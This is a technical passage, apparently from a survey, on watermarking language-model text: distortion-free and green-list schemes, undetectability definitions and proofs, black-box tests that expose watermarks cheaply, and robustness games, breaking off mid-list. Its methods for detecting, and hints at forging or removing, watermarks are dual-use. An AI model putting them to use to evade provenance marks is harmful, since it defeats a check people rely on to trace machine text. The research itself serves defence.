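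### One response, several responses, any number

Many watermark designers promise that their schemes are "distortion-free", a term that can mean much less than undetectability. In its weakest sense, it concerns only the choice of a single token. For example, *inverse sampling* divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each candidate token and as long as its probability, and picks the token whose segment contains a random number. Each token then has exactly the probability that the model gave it. *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (2024) lists three types of distortion-free rule, including inverse sampling.

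The rule preserves the distribution only if the random number is fresh. In a watermark, the number is computed from the secret key and some context, such as the last few tokens or the position in the text. The guarantee fails when the same combination comes up again, which can happen within a single response. In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) report a clearly noticeable bias in schemes that use the last few tokens when the prompt is "Give me a list of 20 movies." List entries tend to begin alike, so the same context recurs and the scheme makes the same choice again.

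Kuditipudi and colleagues ask for more. Averaged over all keys, a whole response must have exactly the distribution of the original model, so that for every prompt and every text x,

Pr[Wat_sk(prompt) = x] = Pr[Model(prompt) = x].

This equation requires exact equality and involves no adversary or security parameter. However, a scheme can satisfy it and still be useless to anyone who sends more than one prompt.

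A simple scheme described by Christ and colleagues shows why. Tokens are 0 or 1, and the key is a list of random numbers u₁, …, u_L between 0 and 1. At position j, Wat outputs 1 if u_j is at most the model's probability of a 1, and otherwise outputs 0. Since each u_j is random, a single response of up to L tokens has exactly the right distribution. But if the model responds to a prompt with L fair coin flips, Wat outputs 1 wherever u_j ≤ 1/2, which gives the same L tokens every time. D sends this prompt to the challenge oracle twice and outputs 1 if the responses are identical. This happens with probability 1 for Wat and 2^(−L) for the original model, so D's advantage is 1 − 2^(−L), or about 0.999 for ten tokens.

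D can detect the correlation between responses even when the prompts differ. Suppose that each token is a 1 with probability 0.7 after one prompt and 0.3 after another. Two independent responses would agree at 42% of positions on average. Wat's responses agree at 60%, because both contain a 1 wherever u_j ≤ 0.3 and a 0 wherever u_j > 0.7. Over 100 tokens, this difference is more than three standard deviations, and D needs only two prompts to observe it.

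Each of these responses is fine on its own, but someone who asks for a birthday party idea, dislikes it and asks again will get the same idea. Song and Shahabi say that guarantees for a single query give "a false sense of security" about quality, since people usually interact with a model over many rounds.

Kuditipudi and colleagues reduce the repetition by arranging the key in a circle and starting each response at a random position. Several responses together then look exactly like the original model's if no part of the key is used twice. With 2,048 numbers on the circle and responses of 100 tokens, two responses have about a 10% chance of using overlapping parts of the key. If a user sends the same prompt 54 times, two of the responses will probably start at the same position and so be identical. With 256 numbers, 20 times is enough.

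A provider who knows that a user will see at most k responses can use a key long enough to give each response its own random numbers, but Ver then has to search a longer key. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn) shows that this approach cannot be extended to an unlimited number of responses. If Wat picks one of ℓ stored seeds for each response, Ver has to try all ℓ, while a user who repeats a prompt finds a repeated response after roughly √ℓ queries. With a trillion seeds, Ver makes a trillion comparisons for every text it checks, and the user needs about 1.2 million queries. Because √ℓ is smaller than ℓ, D can win in polynomial time whenever Ver runs in polynomial time.

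*Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* makes detection time depend less on the number of possible responses. At each token, Wat moves forward on the circle by a random number of steps between 1 and d, so the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the length of the text. Ver finds the best path without listing them all. Detection on a 256-token text took about 8 seconds with d = 2, compared with 34 minutes for the paper's own implementation of Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme. However, the paper claims undetectability only for a separate, theoretical construction.

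Undetectability covers any polynomial number of responses, but it requires that no PPT algorithm can distinguish the watermarked model from the original, not that their output distributions are exactly equal. It therefore implies only a computational version of the single-response guarantee. Christ and colleagues meet the definition with a PRF whose input is derived from the opening tokens of each response, which leaves far more possible seeds than Ver could list.

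### Favouring some tokens over others

Kirchenbauer and colleagues' 2023 scheme is not designed to preserve the distribution. At each step, it uses the key and the previous token to divide the token set into a "green" and a "red" list, then adds a constant δ to the *logit* of every green token. Logits are the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities, and adding δ multiplies a token's weight by e^δ before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. Ver counts green tokens and flags a text that has too many.

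With δ = 2, a green token's probability is multiplied by about 7.4 before renormalization. If "overcast" is green, "grey" is red and the original model gives each a 50% probability, Wat outputs "overcast" 88% of the time. This bias recurs whenever the same token comes before, under the same key, so D could repeat the prompt 100 times and expect "overcast" about 88 times instead of 50.

Averaging over keys does not remove the distortion. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and each token is green with probability 1/2. If both have the same colour, the probabilities do not change. If only the likely token is green, its probability rises to 0.985, and if only the unlikely one is green, the likely token's probability drops to 0.55. Its average probability is therefore 0.83 rather than 0.9, so unlikely words appear more often than they should, even when a user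 sees only one token.

*Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* measures how watermarking affects text from two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. The green list noticeably changed the text's *perplexity*, a measure of how unlikely the text is under a model, while the distortion-free schemes stayed close to unwatermarked text. But perplexity is computed for one text at a time, so a scheme that returned the same answer each time a prompt was repeated would also pass this test.

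### Letting the adversary choose the model

That paper also proposes a game that looks stricter, in which the adversary chooses the language model as well as the prompts. The game is called IND-CPA, after the encryption term "indistinguishability under a chosen-plaintext attack", with prompts in place of plaintexts.

1. The challenger runs Gen and keeps the key sk.
2. The adversary may name any language model it likes, and receives text that Wat generates from that model with the key sk. It can do this repeatedly.
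3. The adversary names one final model.
4. The challenger flips a coin. Depending on the result, it returns one text from that model, either with the watermark or without it.
5. The adversary guesses which it was.

The advantage in this game is |Pr[the guess is right] − 1/2|. An adversary that is always right has an advantage of 1/2, so advantages are half as large as in the game of Christ and colleagues.

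The paper justifies letting the adversary choose the model by claiming that a suitable prompt can make a model produce any distribution, so choosing a prompt amounts to choosing a model. Real chatbots do not follow instructions that precisely, but the claim is exactly true of an artificial model that reads a description of another model in its prompt and imitates it. A scheme that is undetectable for every model is undetectable for this one, so the adversary gains nothing from choosing the model. Christ and colleagues prove undetectability for every model, so their scheme is undetectable in this game too.

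Limiting the adversary to one challenge text makes little difference. Suppose a distinguisher D can tell q watermarked responses from q ordinary ones. If we replace the ordinary responses with watermarked ones one at a time, at least one of the q replacements must account for at least 1/q of D's advantage. An adversary can place its single challenge text at that position. Seeing polynomially many responses therefore increases the advantage by at most a polynomial factor, so a negligible advantage remains negligible.

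An adversary who can choose the model can detect some watermarks very easily. Suppose the random numbers in Aaronson's scheme depend on the last four tokens, and the adversary chooses a model that writes only "heads" or "tails", each with probability one half. Under the watermark, each of the 16 possible four-token sequences determines the next token, so the text must soon enter a loop of at most 16 tokens and stay there. Fair coin flips would almost never do this.

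The paper proves that if a watermark's output from a uniformly random model can be described by a suitable automaton with polynomially many states, then a known learning algorithm can estimate that output distribution from polynomially many samples and expose the watermark. It applies this theorem to the schemes of Kirchenbauer, Aaronson, Kuditipudi and their colleagues. For schemes that depend on the last few tokens, the automaton has one state for each possible sequence of those tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and sequences of four, that is 10²⁰ states, far too many to learn. The practical danger is with models or prompts that leave only a few tokens to choose from.

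### Why the distinguisher must be efficient

Christ and colleagues prove that no scheme with a short key can be undetectable to an adversary with unlimited time. For example, a scheme might have a 128-bit key, and its Ver might flag all of Wat's responses to some prompt but, under every key, only about one in a million (2⁻²⁰) of the original model's. D collects ten responses from the challenge oracle and runs Ver on them with every possible key. If the oracle is Wat, the real key flags all ten. If it is the original model, any particular key flags all ten with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰, so the chance that at least one of the 2¹²⁸ keys does is at most 2⁻⁷². D needs only ten queries, but trying every key would take an infeasible amount of computing time.

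The theorem has weaker assumptions. Let K be the length of the key in bits, and suppose there is a prompt for which Ver flags at least a fraction ε of Wat's responses, where ε is at least one over some polynomial in λ. The scheme must be sound, but soundness limits false alarms only on average over keys. A few bad keys may still make Ver flag a great deal of ordinary text, which is why D needs access to the original model.

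1. Soundness and an averaging argument show that, for at least about ε/2 of all keys, Ver flags more than ε² of Wat's responses but less than ε²/2 of the original model's.
2. D collects a number of responses proportional to K/ε² from each oracle.
3. For every possible key, D runs Ver on both collections. It looks for a key under which Ver flags a clearly larger share of the challenge responses than of the original ones. A bad key flags many texts in both collections, so it does not mislead D.
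4. If such a key exists, D concludes that the challenge oracle is Wat.

A small sample might look watermarked under one of the 2^K keys by chance. But the probability of a misleading sample falls exponentially with its size, so a sample of size proportional to K makes all 2^K comparisons reliable at once. D then succeeds with an advantage of about ε/2, using polynomially many queries but exponential time.

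An ordinary user can obtain all the information needed to expose the watermark, and only the difficulty of searching for the key protects it. Checking any one key is quick, so the search would be easy if P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. A proof without unproved assumptions that such a scheme is undetectable would therefore also prove P ≠ NP. This is why proofs in this field start from assumptions such as the existence of one-way functions.

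The number of queries grows with K, which allows one exception. Christ and colleagues note that a scheme can withstand an adversary with unlimited time if the adversary sees only a limited number of responses and the key is a long list of random values, each used once. The key would have to grow with the amount of text the model writes.

### Testing real watermarks without the original model

The game gives D access to the original model and sets no fixed limit on its queries. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) examines how well an ordinary user could detect a watermark, and develops statistical tests for three families of watermark. The tester sends prompts and reads the responses, without access to token probabilities, an unwatermarked copy of the model or settings such as the sampling temperature.

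The test for green-list schemes relies on the lists depending only on the last few tokens. Counting how often the model picks a word is not enough, because unwatermarked models also favor some words. Instead, each prompt asks the model to complete a sentence with a random word from a list of fruits. The sentence ends in a digit repeated enough times to fill the window that determines the lists. The prompts vary both the start of the sentence and the digit. An ordinary model's preference for one fruit should not depend strongly on the digit. With a watermark, the preference changes with the digit in the same way whatever the start of the sentence.

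The test for schemes with a fixed key, such as that of Kuditipudi and colleagues, sends one prompt 1,000 times and counts how many responses are distinct in their first 50 tokens. The original model should almost never repeat itself over that length. With a key of 256 numbers, only about 251 of the 1,000 responses should be distinct, and with 2,048 numbers, about 791. The count can also be used to estimate the key's length. Across five models, the estimates for the 2,048-number key ranged from 1,831 to 2,107.

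The third family consists of schemes that keep a cache of recent contexts. When a context repeats, Wat leaves the watermark out to avoid the bias that comes from reusing random numbers. The tester can detect this by asking the model to choose between two fruits while the context is in the cache, which reveals the original probabilities, and asking again after the cache has been cleared. If the two sets of choices differ significantly, the model has this kind of watermark.

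| Watermark family | Queries | Estimated cost | Largest median p-value with the watermark present | p-values for GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green lists | at least 9,000 | under $3 | 0.020 | 0.998, 0.638, 0.683 |
| Fixed key | 1,000 | under $0.30 | 0.0000018 | 0.938, 0.844, 0.938 |
| Cache of contexts | 150 | under $0.10 | 0.018 | 0.51, 0.135, 0.478 |

The fourth column covers Mistral 7B and the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, all open models, with several settings of each watermark. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the watermark were absent. When a model had the watermark being tested for, the median p-value was always below the usual threshold of 0.05. When a model had no watermark or one from another family, no test rejected the hypothesis that its watermark was absent. Gloaguen and colleagues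 found the same pattern in four more models.

The tests found no evidence of a watermark in the three commercial models, but this result is inconclusive because the tests can miss a watermark and have no theoretical guarantee of how often they succeed. The results also don't cover today's models, since Anthropic announced its watermark more than two years later. The tests do show that a scheme that preserves the distribution in theory can still be detected for less than a dollar if the theory assumes that the key never repeats or that the cache is never cleared.

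### Whether a watermark needs this much

Steganography fails if an observer can tell that a message exists. Christ and Gunn concede in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* that the case for undetectability is less clear for watermarks, since users might accept noticeable changes if the text is still good. A provider such as Anthropic, which has announced its watermark, has no reason to hide that it exists.

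Gloaguen and colleagues give some reasons to keep a watermark secret. Knowing that a model has a watermark, and which kind, helps people who want to forge or remove it, and may lead others to choose a different model. Announcing the watermark already reveals that it exists. The announcement need not reveal the details of the scheme, but cryptographers usually assume that the adversary knows those anyway.

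Christ and Gunn reply that people use language models for so many purposes that nobody can measure the quality of the output for all of them. A provider that tests essays, code and translations learns nothing about the uses it did not test, and the example of perplexity shows that a reasonable measure can miss a serious defect. Undetectability preserves quality for every use, provided that the definition of quality is efficiently computable and does not involve the key.

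This is a strong argument for undetectability, but it doesn't show that undetectability is worth any tradeoff. A provider might reasonably accept a small, measured loss of quality if it made the watermark easier to find in short or edited texts. Gloaguen and colleagues tried a version of Aaronson's scheme that waits until the text contains enough entropy, an idea borrowed from Christ and colleagues. In preliminary tests, this version's watermark was harder to expose but also weaker.

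## Building an undetectable watermark from a pseudorandom function and proving it secure

Christ and colleagues construct a scheme that is undetectable, sound and complete in the senses defined above, assuming only that pseudorandom functions exist. They begin with a simpler scheme that contains the main idea of the proof but requires too much computation to be practical.

### Drawing responses until the hash is zero

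Suppose Wat and Ver share a secret random function O that maps every text to b bits. Suppose, for now, that the model never gives any complete response a probability above 2^(−5λ). Wat draws a complete response x from the model and outputs it if all b bits of O(x) are zero. Otherwise it draws again. Ver flags a text if O maps it to b zeros.

Ver then flags every response from Wat, and it flags a text written without knowledge of O with probability 2^(−b). Each draw passes the test with the same probability, so Wat needs 2^b draws on average. With b = 10, Wat runs the model about 1,024 times per response, and Ver flags about one human text in 1,024.

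Wat can discard responses without changing the output distribution as long as it never applies O to the same text twice. Suppose Wat instead tossed ten coins after each draw and output the first response for which they all came up heads. The coins have nothing to do with the text, so every response would keep its original probability. O(x) behaves like fresh coin tosses when x is new. When a text comes up again, O gives the same result as before, so a text that failed once will always fail, and a user could notice that some answers never appear.

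Under the assumption about the model, repeats almost never happen. If b ≤ λ, a distinguisher that sends 2^λ prompts causes at most about 2^(2λ) draws. These form fewer than 2^(4λ) pairs, and the two draws in a pair coincide with probability at most 2^(−5λ), so the chance of any repeat is below about 2^(−λ).

The assumption fails for a question whose only answers are "yes" and "no". With b = 10, both answers fail the test for 99.8% of all functions O, and then Wat never finishes. Christ and colleagues therefore have Wat draw a response and compute its empirical entropy. If the entropy is at most 6λ, Wat outputs the response unchanged. Otherwise, Wat applies the test and, if the response fails, draws again until a response has more than 6λ bits of entropy and passes.

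Let p be the probability that a response has more than 6λ bits of entropy. If p is at most 2^(−λ), a distinguisher will almost certainly never see such a response. If p is larger, each high-entropy response has probability below 2^(−6λ)/p < 2^(−5λ) among the high-entropy ones, so the earlier argument applies to them. Wat still runs the model only 1 + 2^b times on average, because the loop takes about 2^b/p draws but Wat enters it with probability at most p. But if b = 10 and p is one in a million, a user who triggers the loop waits for about a billion runs of the model.

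### Why the simple scheme raises too many false alarms

A random function on all possible texts is too large to store, and Wat can't generate its values as they come up, because Ver needs the same ones. The scheme therefore replaces the random function with a PRF that has a secret key. The proof must show that any algorithm that detects this replacement could be used to distinguish the PRF from a random function. That distinguisher must run Wat, which takes time proportional to 2^b, but a PRF is only secure against polynomial-time distinguishers. So 2^b must be at most polynomial in λ, and b can be at most a constant multiple of log λ.

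The false-alarm rate is 2^(−b), which is at least one over a polynomial and therefore not negligible. At λ = 128, setting b = log₂ λ = 7 requires 128 runs of the model per response and produces one false alarm in 128 texts. Lowering the rate to one in a million would take a million runs per response. A better PRF would not help, since Wat needs these runs whichever PRF it uses.

The scheme's one advantage over the main scheme is that Ver detects every complete response with more than 6λ bits of entropy (768 bits at λ = 128), regardless of the response's length.

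### A seed taken from the response itself

The main scheme chooses text one bit at a time and never rejects anything. Christ and colleagues use the bit encoding described earlier, which represents each GPT-4 token with about 17 bits. The probability that the next bit is 1 is the total probability of the tokens that match the bits so far and continue with a 1, divided by the total probability of all tokens that match the bits so far. If the model gives "overcast" and "grey" a probability of one half each, only the first bit on which their codes differ is uncertain, and it is a fair coin flip. Multiplying the probabilities of a token's bits gives the token's probability, so the encoding leaves the entropy of a text unchanged. From here on, the length L of a text is its number of bits.

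The fixed list of random numbers from the birthday-party example hides the watermark in one response but not across two. A PRF can generate the list as F_sk(1), F_sk(2), …, which removes the limit on length, but every response still uses the same list.

Each response therefore needs its own label r, so that Wat can use the numbers F_sk(r, 1), F_sk(r, 2), … instead. If the label is a counter, the provider has to keep track of it across all users, and Ver has to try every value. If it is a random string, Ver has to learn it somehow, and Wat can't write it into the text. As Christ and colleagues remark, it might as well append "WATERMARK!". Their solution is to use the opening of the response as the label:

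1. Wat sets an entropy counter H to 0. Before each bit, it obtains the model's distribution pᵢ for that bit.
2. While H is below λ, Wat draws the bit xᵢ from pᵢ using real randomness and adds −log₂ pᵢ(xᵢ) to H.
3. When H reaches λ, Wat stores all the bits written so far as the *seed* r.
4. For every later position i, Wat computes F_sk(r, i) and reads the result as a number between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 if this number is at most pᵢ(1) and 0 otherwise.
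5. Wat stops when the bits spell the token that ends the text.

If the response ends before H reaches λ, it carries no watermark. Otherwise, the prompt, the key and the seed determine everything after the seed. Two responses to the same prompt with the same seed are therefore identical, so the scheme's security depends on seeds not repeating.

### How the detector scores a text

Ver does not know where the seed ends, so it tries every prefix of the text as a possible seed. For each candidate r, it computes uⱼ = F_sk(r, j) for all n bits after the prefix. A bit scores ln(1/uⱼ) if it is a 1 and ln(1/(1 − uⱼ)) if it is a 0. Ver flags the text if, for some prefix, the sum of the n scores exceeds

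n + λ√n.

If the model assigns equal probability to 0 and 1 at two positions, with uⱼ = 0.3 at the first and uⱼ = 0.9 at the second, Wat outputs a 1 and then a 0, which score 1.20 and 2.30. Someone who happened to write the opposite bits would score 0.36 and 0.11.

In text written without the key, uⱼ is independent of the bit. Each bit's score is then the logarithm of one over a uniformly random number, which is exponentially distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The total for n bits has mean n and standard deviation √n, so the threshold lies λ standard deviations above the mean.

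In watermarked text, the bit is 1 exactly when uⱼ ≤ p, where p is the model's probability of a 1. The average score is therefore the integral of ln(1/u) from 0 to p plus the integral of ln(1/(1 − u)) from p to 1. Replacing 1 − u by u turns the latter into the integral of ln(1/u) from 0 to 1 − p. Since the integral of ln(1/u) from 0 to any a is a − a ln a, the average is

p − p ln p + (1 − p) − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) = 1 + ln 2 · H(p),

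where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of the bit. The factor ln 2 ≈ 0.693 converts bits into natural logarithms. A fair coin flip scores 1.693 on average, while a bit with p = 0.99 has only 0.08 bits of entropy and scores 1.056.

The average over all possible responses says little about any one of them, so Christ and colleagues also work out the score of a particular response. Suppose the model gave the bit that Wat wrote a probability of q. The number behind it is then uniformly random between 0 and q, so its score is ln(1/q) plus an exponential variable with mean 1. Adding up over the text gives

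total score = ln 2 · (empirical entropy of the n bits) + (sum of n exponential variables).

The last term has the same distribution as the score of unwatermarked text, so the watermark raises the score by ln 2 (about 0.693) for every bit of empirical entropy.

### Undetectability as a chain of games

A proof that no efficient user can notice the watermark has to connect the case where a PRF determines most of the text to the case where the model draws every bit at random. Shoup (2004), in *Sequences of Games*, describes a standard way to organise such proofs. The proof starts from the real game and makes small changes, bounding the effect of each, until the adversary's chance of winning is obvious. Cryptographers often call this a *hybrid argument*, although Shoup would reserve that name for chains in which every change relies on two things being indistinguishable.

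For the watermark, four games are enough. They are versions of the undetectability game that differ only in the distinguisher D's challenge oracle:

- **Game 0:** the oracle is Wat with a random key sk.
- **Game 1:** the oracle is Wat with a truly random function f in place of F_sk.
- **Game 2:** the oracle is Wat with a fresh random number for every bit after the seed, even if the pair (r, i) has come up before.
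- **Game 3:** the oracle is the original model.

The step from Game 0 to Game 1 uses the same reduction as for Alice and the warden. A distinguisher B against the PRF runs D, simulates Wat with its own oracle in place of F_sk, and outputs whatever D outputs. The change in D's probability of outputting 1 between the games therefore equals B's advantage, which is negligible. This works because Wat makes one PRF call per bit and runs in polynomial time. D can't query f itself, just as it can't compute F_sk without the key.

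**From Game 1 to Game 2.** The games are identical unless two responses have the same seed, because f otherwise never receives the same input twice. By Shoup's *Difference Lemma*, if two games proceed identically unless some failure event happens, D's probability of outputting 1 changes by at most the probability of that event.

To bound this probability, suppose that an earlier response had seed r′ and D sends a new prompt. Wat draws the opening of its response with real randomness, so it writes r′ with exactly the probability that the model gives r′ after the new prompt. If that probability is at most 2^(−λ), the seed repeats with probability at most 2^(−λ). If that probability is higher, the entropy counter is still below λ at the end of r′, so Wat continues sampling and the new seed will be longer than r′.

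The counter therefore protects Wat even when D prompts it to copy an earlier response and then continue. The copied words are nearly certain, so they add almost nothing to H. Wat outputs them without a watermark and keeps sampling until it has collected λ bits of entropy from the new text. A scheme that used the first 50 tokens as the seed, whatever their entropy, would be detectable under this attack.

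The seed of the t-th response matches one of the t − 1 earlier seeds with probability at most (t − 1) · 2^(−λ). Summing over q responses, the probability that any seed repeats is less than q²/2 · 2^(−λ).

**From Game 2 to Game 3.** In Game 2, Wat outputs 1 at position i if a fresh uniform number is at most pᵢ(1). This happens with probability exactly pᵢ(1), so Wat is drawing the bit from the model's distribution. Shoup calls a change like the move to Game 3 a *bridging step*, because the challenger computes the same thing differently and D's view stays the same. Mazor and colleagues finish the undetectability proof for their own scheme in the same way.

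Adding up the three steps gives

D's advantage ≤ (B's advantage against the PRF) + q²/2 · 2^(−λ).

Both terms are negligible for polynomially many queries. At λ = 128 and about a trillion (2⁴⁰) responses, the second term is 2⁻⁴⁹, or about two in a quadrillion. A shorter seed makes this term much larger. In slides about the scheme, Christ and colleagues illustrate it with an essay on music and mathematics whose seed has 40 bits of empirical entropy. With seeds of that size, the second term reaches one half after about a million responses, so a company with many users would need longer seeds.

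### Bounding false alarms

For soundness, take any text that does not depend on the key. Running Ver takes polynomial time, so replacing F_sk by a random function f changes the probability of a false alarm by only a negligible amount. For each prefix, the scores of the n remaining bits are then independent exponential variables. Christ and colleagues start from a known inequality for such sums. The probability that the sum is at least n(1 + δ) is at most

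exp(−n(δ − ln(1 + δ))).

Ver's threshold corresponds to δ = λ/√n. The paper shows that, for this δ, the bound is at most (4/5)^λ for every n. Since Ver tries L prefixes, the probability of a false alarm is at most L · (4/5)^λ, which is negligible because L is at most polynomial in λ.

At λ = 20, (4/5)^λ is about 1.2%, so the bound exceeds 1 for any text longer than 86 bits, or about five tokens, and guarantees nothing. At λ = 128, (4/5)^λ is 3.9 × 10⁻¹³ per prefix. Summed over the prefixes of a 34,000-bit text, the bound is 1.3 × 10⁻⁸, or roughly one false alarm in 75 million texts.

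These figures are far too pessimistic because a single bound has to cover every n. The shortest endings are the most likely to cause a false alarm. If only one bit follows the prefix, that bit must score more than 1 + λ, which happens with probability e^(−(1+λ)). At λ = 20 this is 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, and all the longer endings together add less than 1%. So Ver's real false-alarm rate at λ = 20 is below one in a billion, however long the text.

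### Why completeness needs λ√L bits of entropy

Suppose Wat has generated a response with n bits after the seed. When Ver tries the correct prefix, the score has to exceed the threshold n + λ√n. The sum of the exponential variables averages n, and Christ and colleagues show that it falls below n − λ√n with probability at most e^(−λ²/2). So the watermark has to contribute λ√n to offset a low sum and another λ√n to reach the threshold. Each bit of entropy contributes ln 2, so (2/ln 2) · λ√n bits of entropy after the seed are enough.

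The seed itself uses up some entropy. Wat stops collecting when the counter reaches λ, and the last bit adds more than λ only with negligible probability, so the seed takes at most 2λ bits. To keep the formula simple, the proof allows (2/ln 2) · λ√L for it. The result is that Ver detects every response whose empirical entropy is at least

(4/ln 2) · λ√L ≈ 5.77 · λ√L,

except with negligible probability. As the COLT version of the paper notes, linguists have found that entropy per word or sentence stays roughly constant through a text, and Christ and colleagues confirmed this for the output of popular language models. Total entropy therefore grows in proportion to L while the requirement grows like √L, so any sufficiently long text will meet it.

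The most favourable case for a watermark is when every bit is a fair coin flip. Each bit then adds ln 2 ≈ 0.693 to the score on average, so the average score after n bits reaches the threshold of λ√n when n = (λ/ln 2)². The theorem requires L ≥ (4λ/ln 2)², which is 16 times as long.

| Fair coin flips | λ = 20 | λ = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Proved false-alarm bound per prefix, (4/5)^λ | 1.2% | 3.9 × 10⁻¹³ |
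| Bits after the seed when the average score reaches the threshold | 833 | about 34,100 |
| Bits after the seed for a miss rate below 4 in a million | about 1,300 | about 36,800 |
| Length of response for which the theorem guarantees detection | about 13,300 bits | about 546,000 bits |

These lengths are calculated from the constants in the proofs, not measured. At λ = 128, Ver would miss about half of all responses of around 34,100 bits, but the score fluctuates so little that 8% more text, about 36,800 bits, is enough for reliable detection. Most of the gap between 36,800 and 546,000 bits comes from loose bounds in the proof, such as the allowance for the seed.

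At λ = 128, however, the theorem as stated guarantees almost nothing for responses of ordinary length. A text of L bits almost never has much more than L bits of empirical entropy, whatever the model, so the guarantee covers essentially no response shorter than 546,000 bits, or about 32,000 tokens.

Real text is much less random than coin flips. Suppose a model has 1.7 bits of entropy per token, which is 0.1 per bit under the 17-bit encoding. With a tenth of the entropy per bit, the text must be a hundred times longer, so the average score would reach the threshold after 3.4 million bits, or 200,000 tokens. At λ = 20 it would take about 4,900 tokens. A shorter encoding would reduce these numbers, because bits with no entropy add noise to the score without adding signal. Christ and colleagues mention Huffman coding, which gives common tokens shorter codes.

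### Detecting a quoted passage

If someone quotes only the middle of a response, the seed is missing and Ver can't detect the watermark. Christ and colleagues solve this by updating the seed throughout the text. Wat generates the first block without a watermark. Once a block of ℓ bits contains (2/ln 2) · λ√ℓ bits of entropy, it becomes the seed for the next block and the counter resets to zero. Ver tries every substring of the text as a seed, with every possible end point for the block that follows.

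A quoted passage usually begins in the middle of a block. To be sure of detection, it must contain the rest of that block, then a complete block that serves as the seed, then another complete block that carries the mark. This requires (8/ln 2) · λ√L bits, which with fair coin flips is about 53,300 bits at λ = 20 and 2.2 million at λ = 128. Cohen and colleagues later proved that detection also works for users who refine their prompts over many queries.

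The undetectability proof needs an extra argument because every seed after the first is the output of a PRF and contains no new randomness. In the game with a random function, a block generated from a new seed has exactly the distribution of ordinary model text. Such a block matches an earlier one only with negligible probability, so it gives the next block a new seed, and the same reasoning applies again.

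The pseudocode in the preprint computes F_sk from the seed and the position in the whole response, which someone who has only an excerpt can't know. The published version counts the position from the seed instead, so it no longer matters where the excerpt starts.

This flexibility makes Ver slower and weakens the proved bound on false alarms. There are at most L³ combinations of seed and end point, so the bound becomes L³ · (4/5)^λ. At λ = 128, this bound exceeds 1 for texts longer than about 13,600 bits, or 800 tokens. Again the true probability is far smaller, below 10⁻⁴⁷ for 1,000 tokens. The running time is a more serious problem. A text of 1,000 tokens has 17,000 bits and requires about L³/6, or 800 billion, PRF evaluations, which take more than two hours at 100 million per second.

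### Choosing the threshold separately

In these constructions, λ sets the length of the key, the entropy of the seed and the number of standard deviations in Ver's threshold. The first two protect undetectability and have to be large. With a 20-bit key, for example, an attacker could try all of the roughly one million possibilities. The threshold only controls false alarms, and the 128 standard deviations it uses with λ = 128 are far more than any application needs. The proof doesn't require the same value for all three, and the scheme remains sound as long as the multiplier in the threshold grows faster than log λ.

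With a 128-bit key, a 128-bit seed and a multiplier of 20, the false-alarm rate is still below one in a billion. For fair coin flips, reliable detection takes about 1,400 bits, including the seed, instead of nearly 37,000.

A threshold based directly on the tail inequality would do better still for long texts. For example, in a response of 1,000 tokens with 1.7 bits of entropy per token, the seed takes up about 75 tokens, and the rest scores on average 8.7 standard deviations above the mean of unwatermarked text. By the inequality used in the soundness proof, the chance that any of the 17,000 prefixes of an unwatermarked text reaches this score is below one in 100 billion. A response of this length therefore contains a strong signal, even though the theorem gives no guarantee for it at λ = 128.

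These are calculations, and a real system could behave differently. In 2024, Gloaguen and colleagues wrote that the scheme had not yet been validated experimentally and that existing evaluations suggested it would be hard to make practical, mainly because generation was slow.

A better threshold does not remove the √L from the entropy requirement. The resampling scheme needs only 6λ bits of entropy at any length, but it is not sound. Christ and colleagues leave open whether an undetectable and sound scheme can detect every response whose entropy exceeds a bound that does not grow with the text's length.

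## Robustness: what the adversary has seen and what it may change

Substring completeness guarantees detection when someone quotes a long enough passage of a response word for word. *Robustness* extends this guarantee to edited text. A definition of robustness has to specify which edits Ver must withstand and what the adversary knows when making them. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) treats these as independent choices. So if two schemes both withstand changes to 10% of a text, one might cover only random typing errors, while the other covers edits by an adversary who has studied thousands of responses.

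### Which edits count

The simplest rule requires an unbroken passage of the response to survive in the edited text. Christ and colleagues use this rule, as do Fairoze and colleagues. Other papers measure the distance between the response and the edited text. The *Hamming distance* between two texts of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ, so it counts only substitutions. The *edit distance* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other.

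Suppose an editor replaces every tenth token of a 300-token response. Only 10% of the positions have changed, but the longest unbroken passage is now nine tokens, so the first rule gives no guarantee. If the editor instead deletes only the first token, the other 299 survive in a row and the edit distance is 1. But each of them has moved by one position, so comparing the whole texts position by position finds almost no matches.

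Comparing passages instead of whole texts solves this problem, and it also covers the case where someone pastes an excerpt into their own writing. All the robustness conditions that Cohen and colleagues reviewed apply to passages. But Hamming distance still fails when deletions are scattered through a text.

Cohen and colleagues leave the choice of rule open. Their *robustness condition* R can be any efficient, deterministic program that takes the security parameter, the prompts, the responses and a candidate text, and outputs 1 or 0. R is a *closeness predicate*, a yes-or-no rule for whether a text counts as derived from the model's output. It outputs 1 if the candidate is close enough to the responses and the relevant passages had enough entropy. R needs the prompts because the entropy of a passage depends on them. In a later section, R will count how many blocks of the model's text survive.

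Robustness requires Ver to flag the text if R outputs 1 and allows either result if R outputs 0. For example, R will usually output 0 for an essay that keeps one sentence from a response, but soundness does not rule out flagging the essay, because the sentence depends on the key. Completeness is the special case in which the text is an unedited response.

### Three games

In each of the following games, the challenger runs Gen and keeps the key sk. The adversary wins if the final text x̂ satisfies R and Ver outputs no. A scheme is robust for a given game and R if every PPT adversary wins with only negligible probability.

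In the *blind* game, the adversary commits to its edits before any text exists:

1. The adversary chooses a prompt and an editing rule, such as "replace each token with probability 1/4 by a random synonym".
2. The challenger generates a response x with Wat and applies the rule to obtain x̂.

In the *one-response* game, the adversary reads the text before changing it:

1. The adversary chooses a prompt without any information about the key.
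2. The challenger generates a response x with Wat and shows it to the adversary.
3. The adversary writes x̂.

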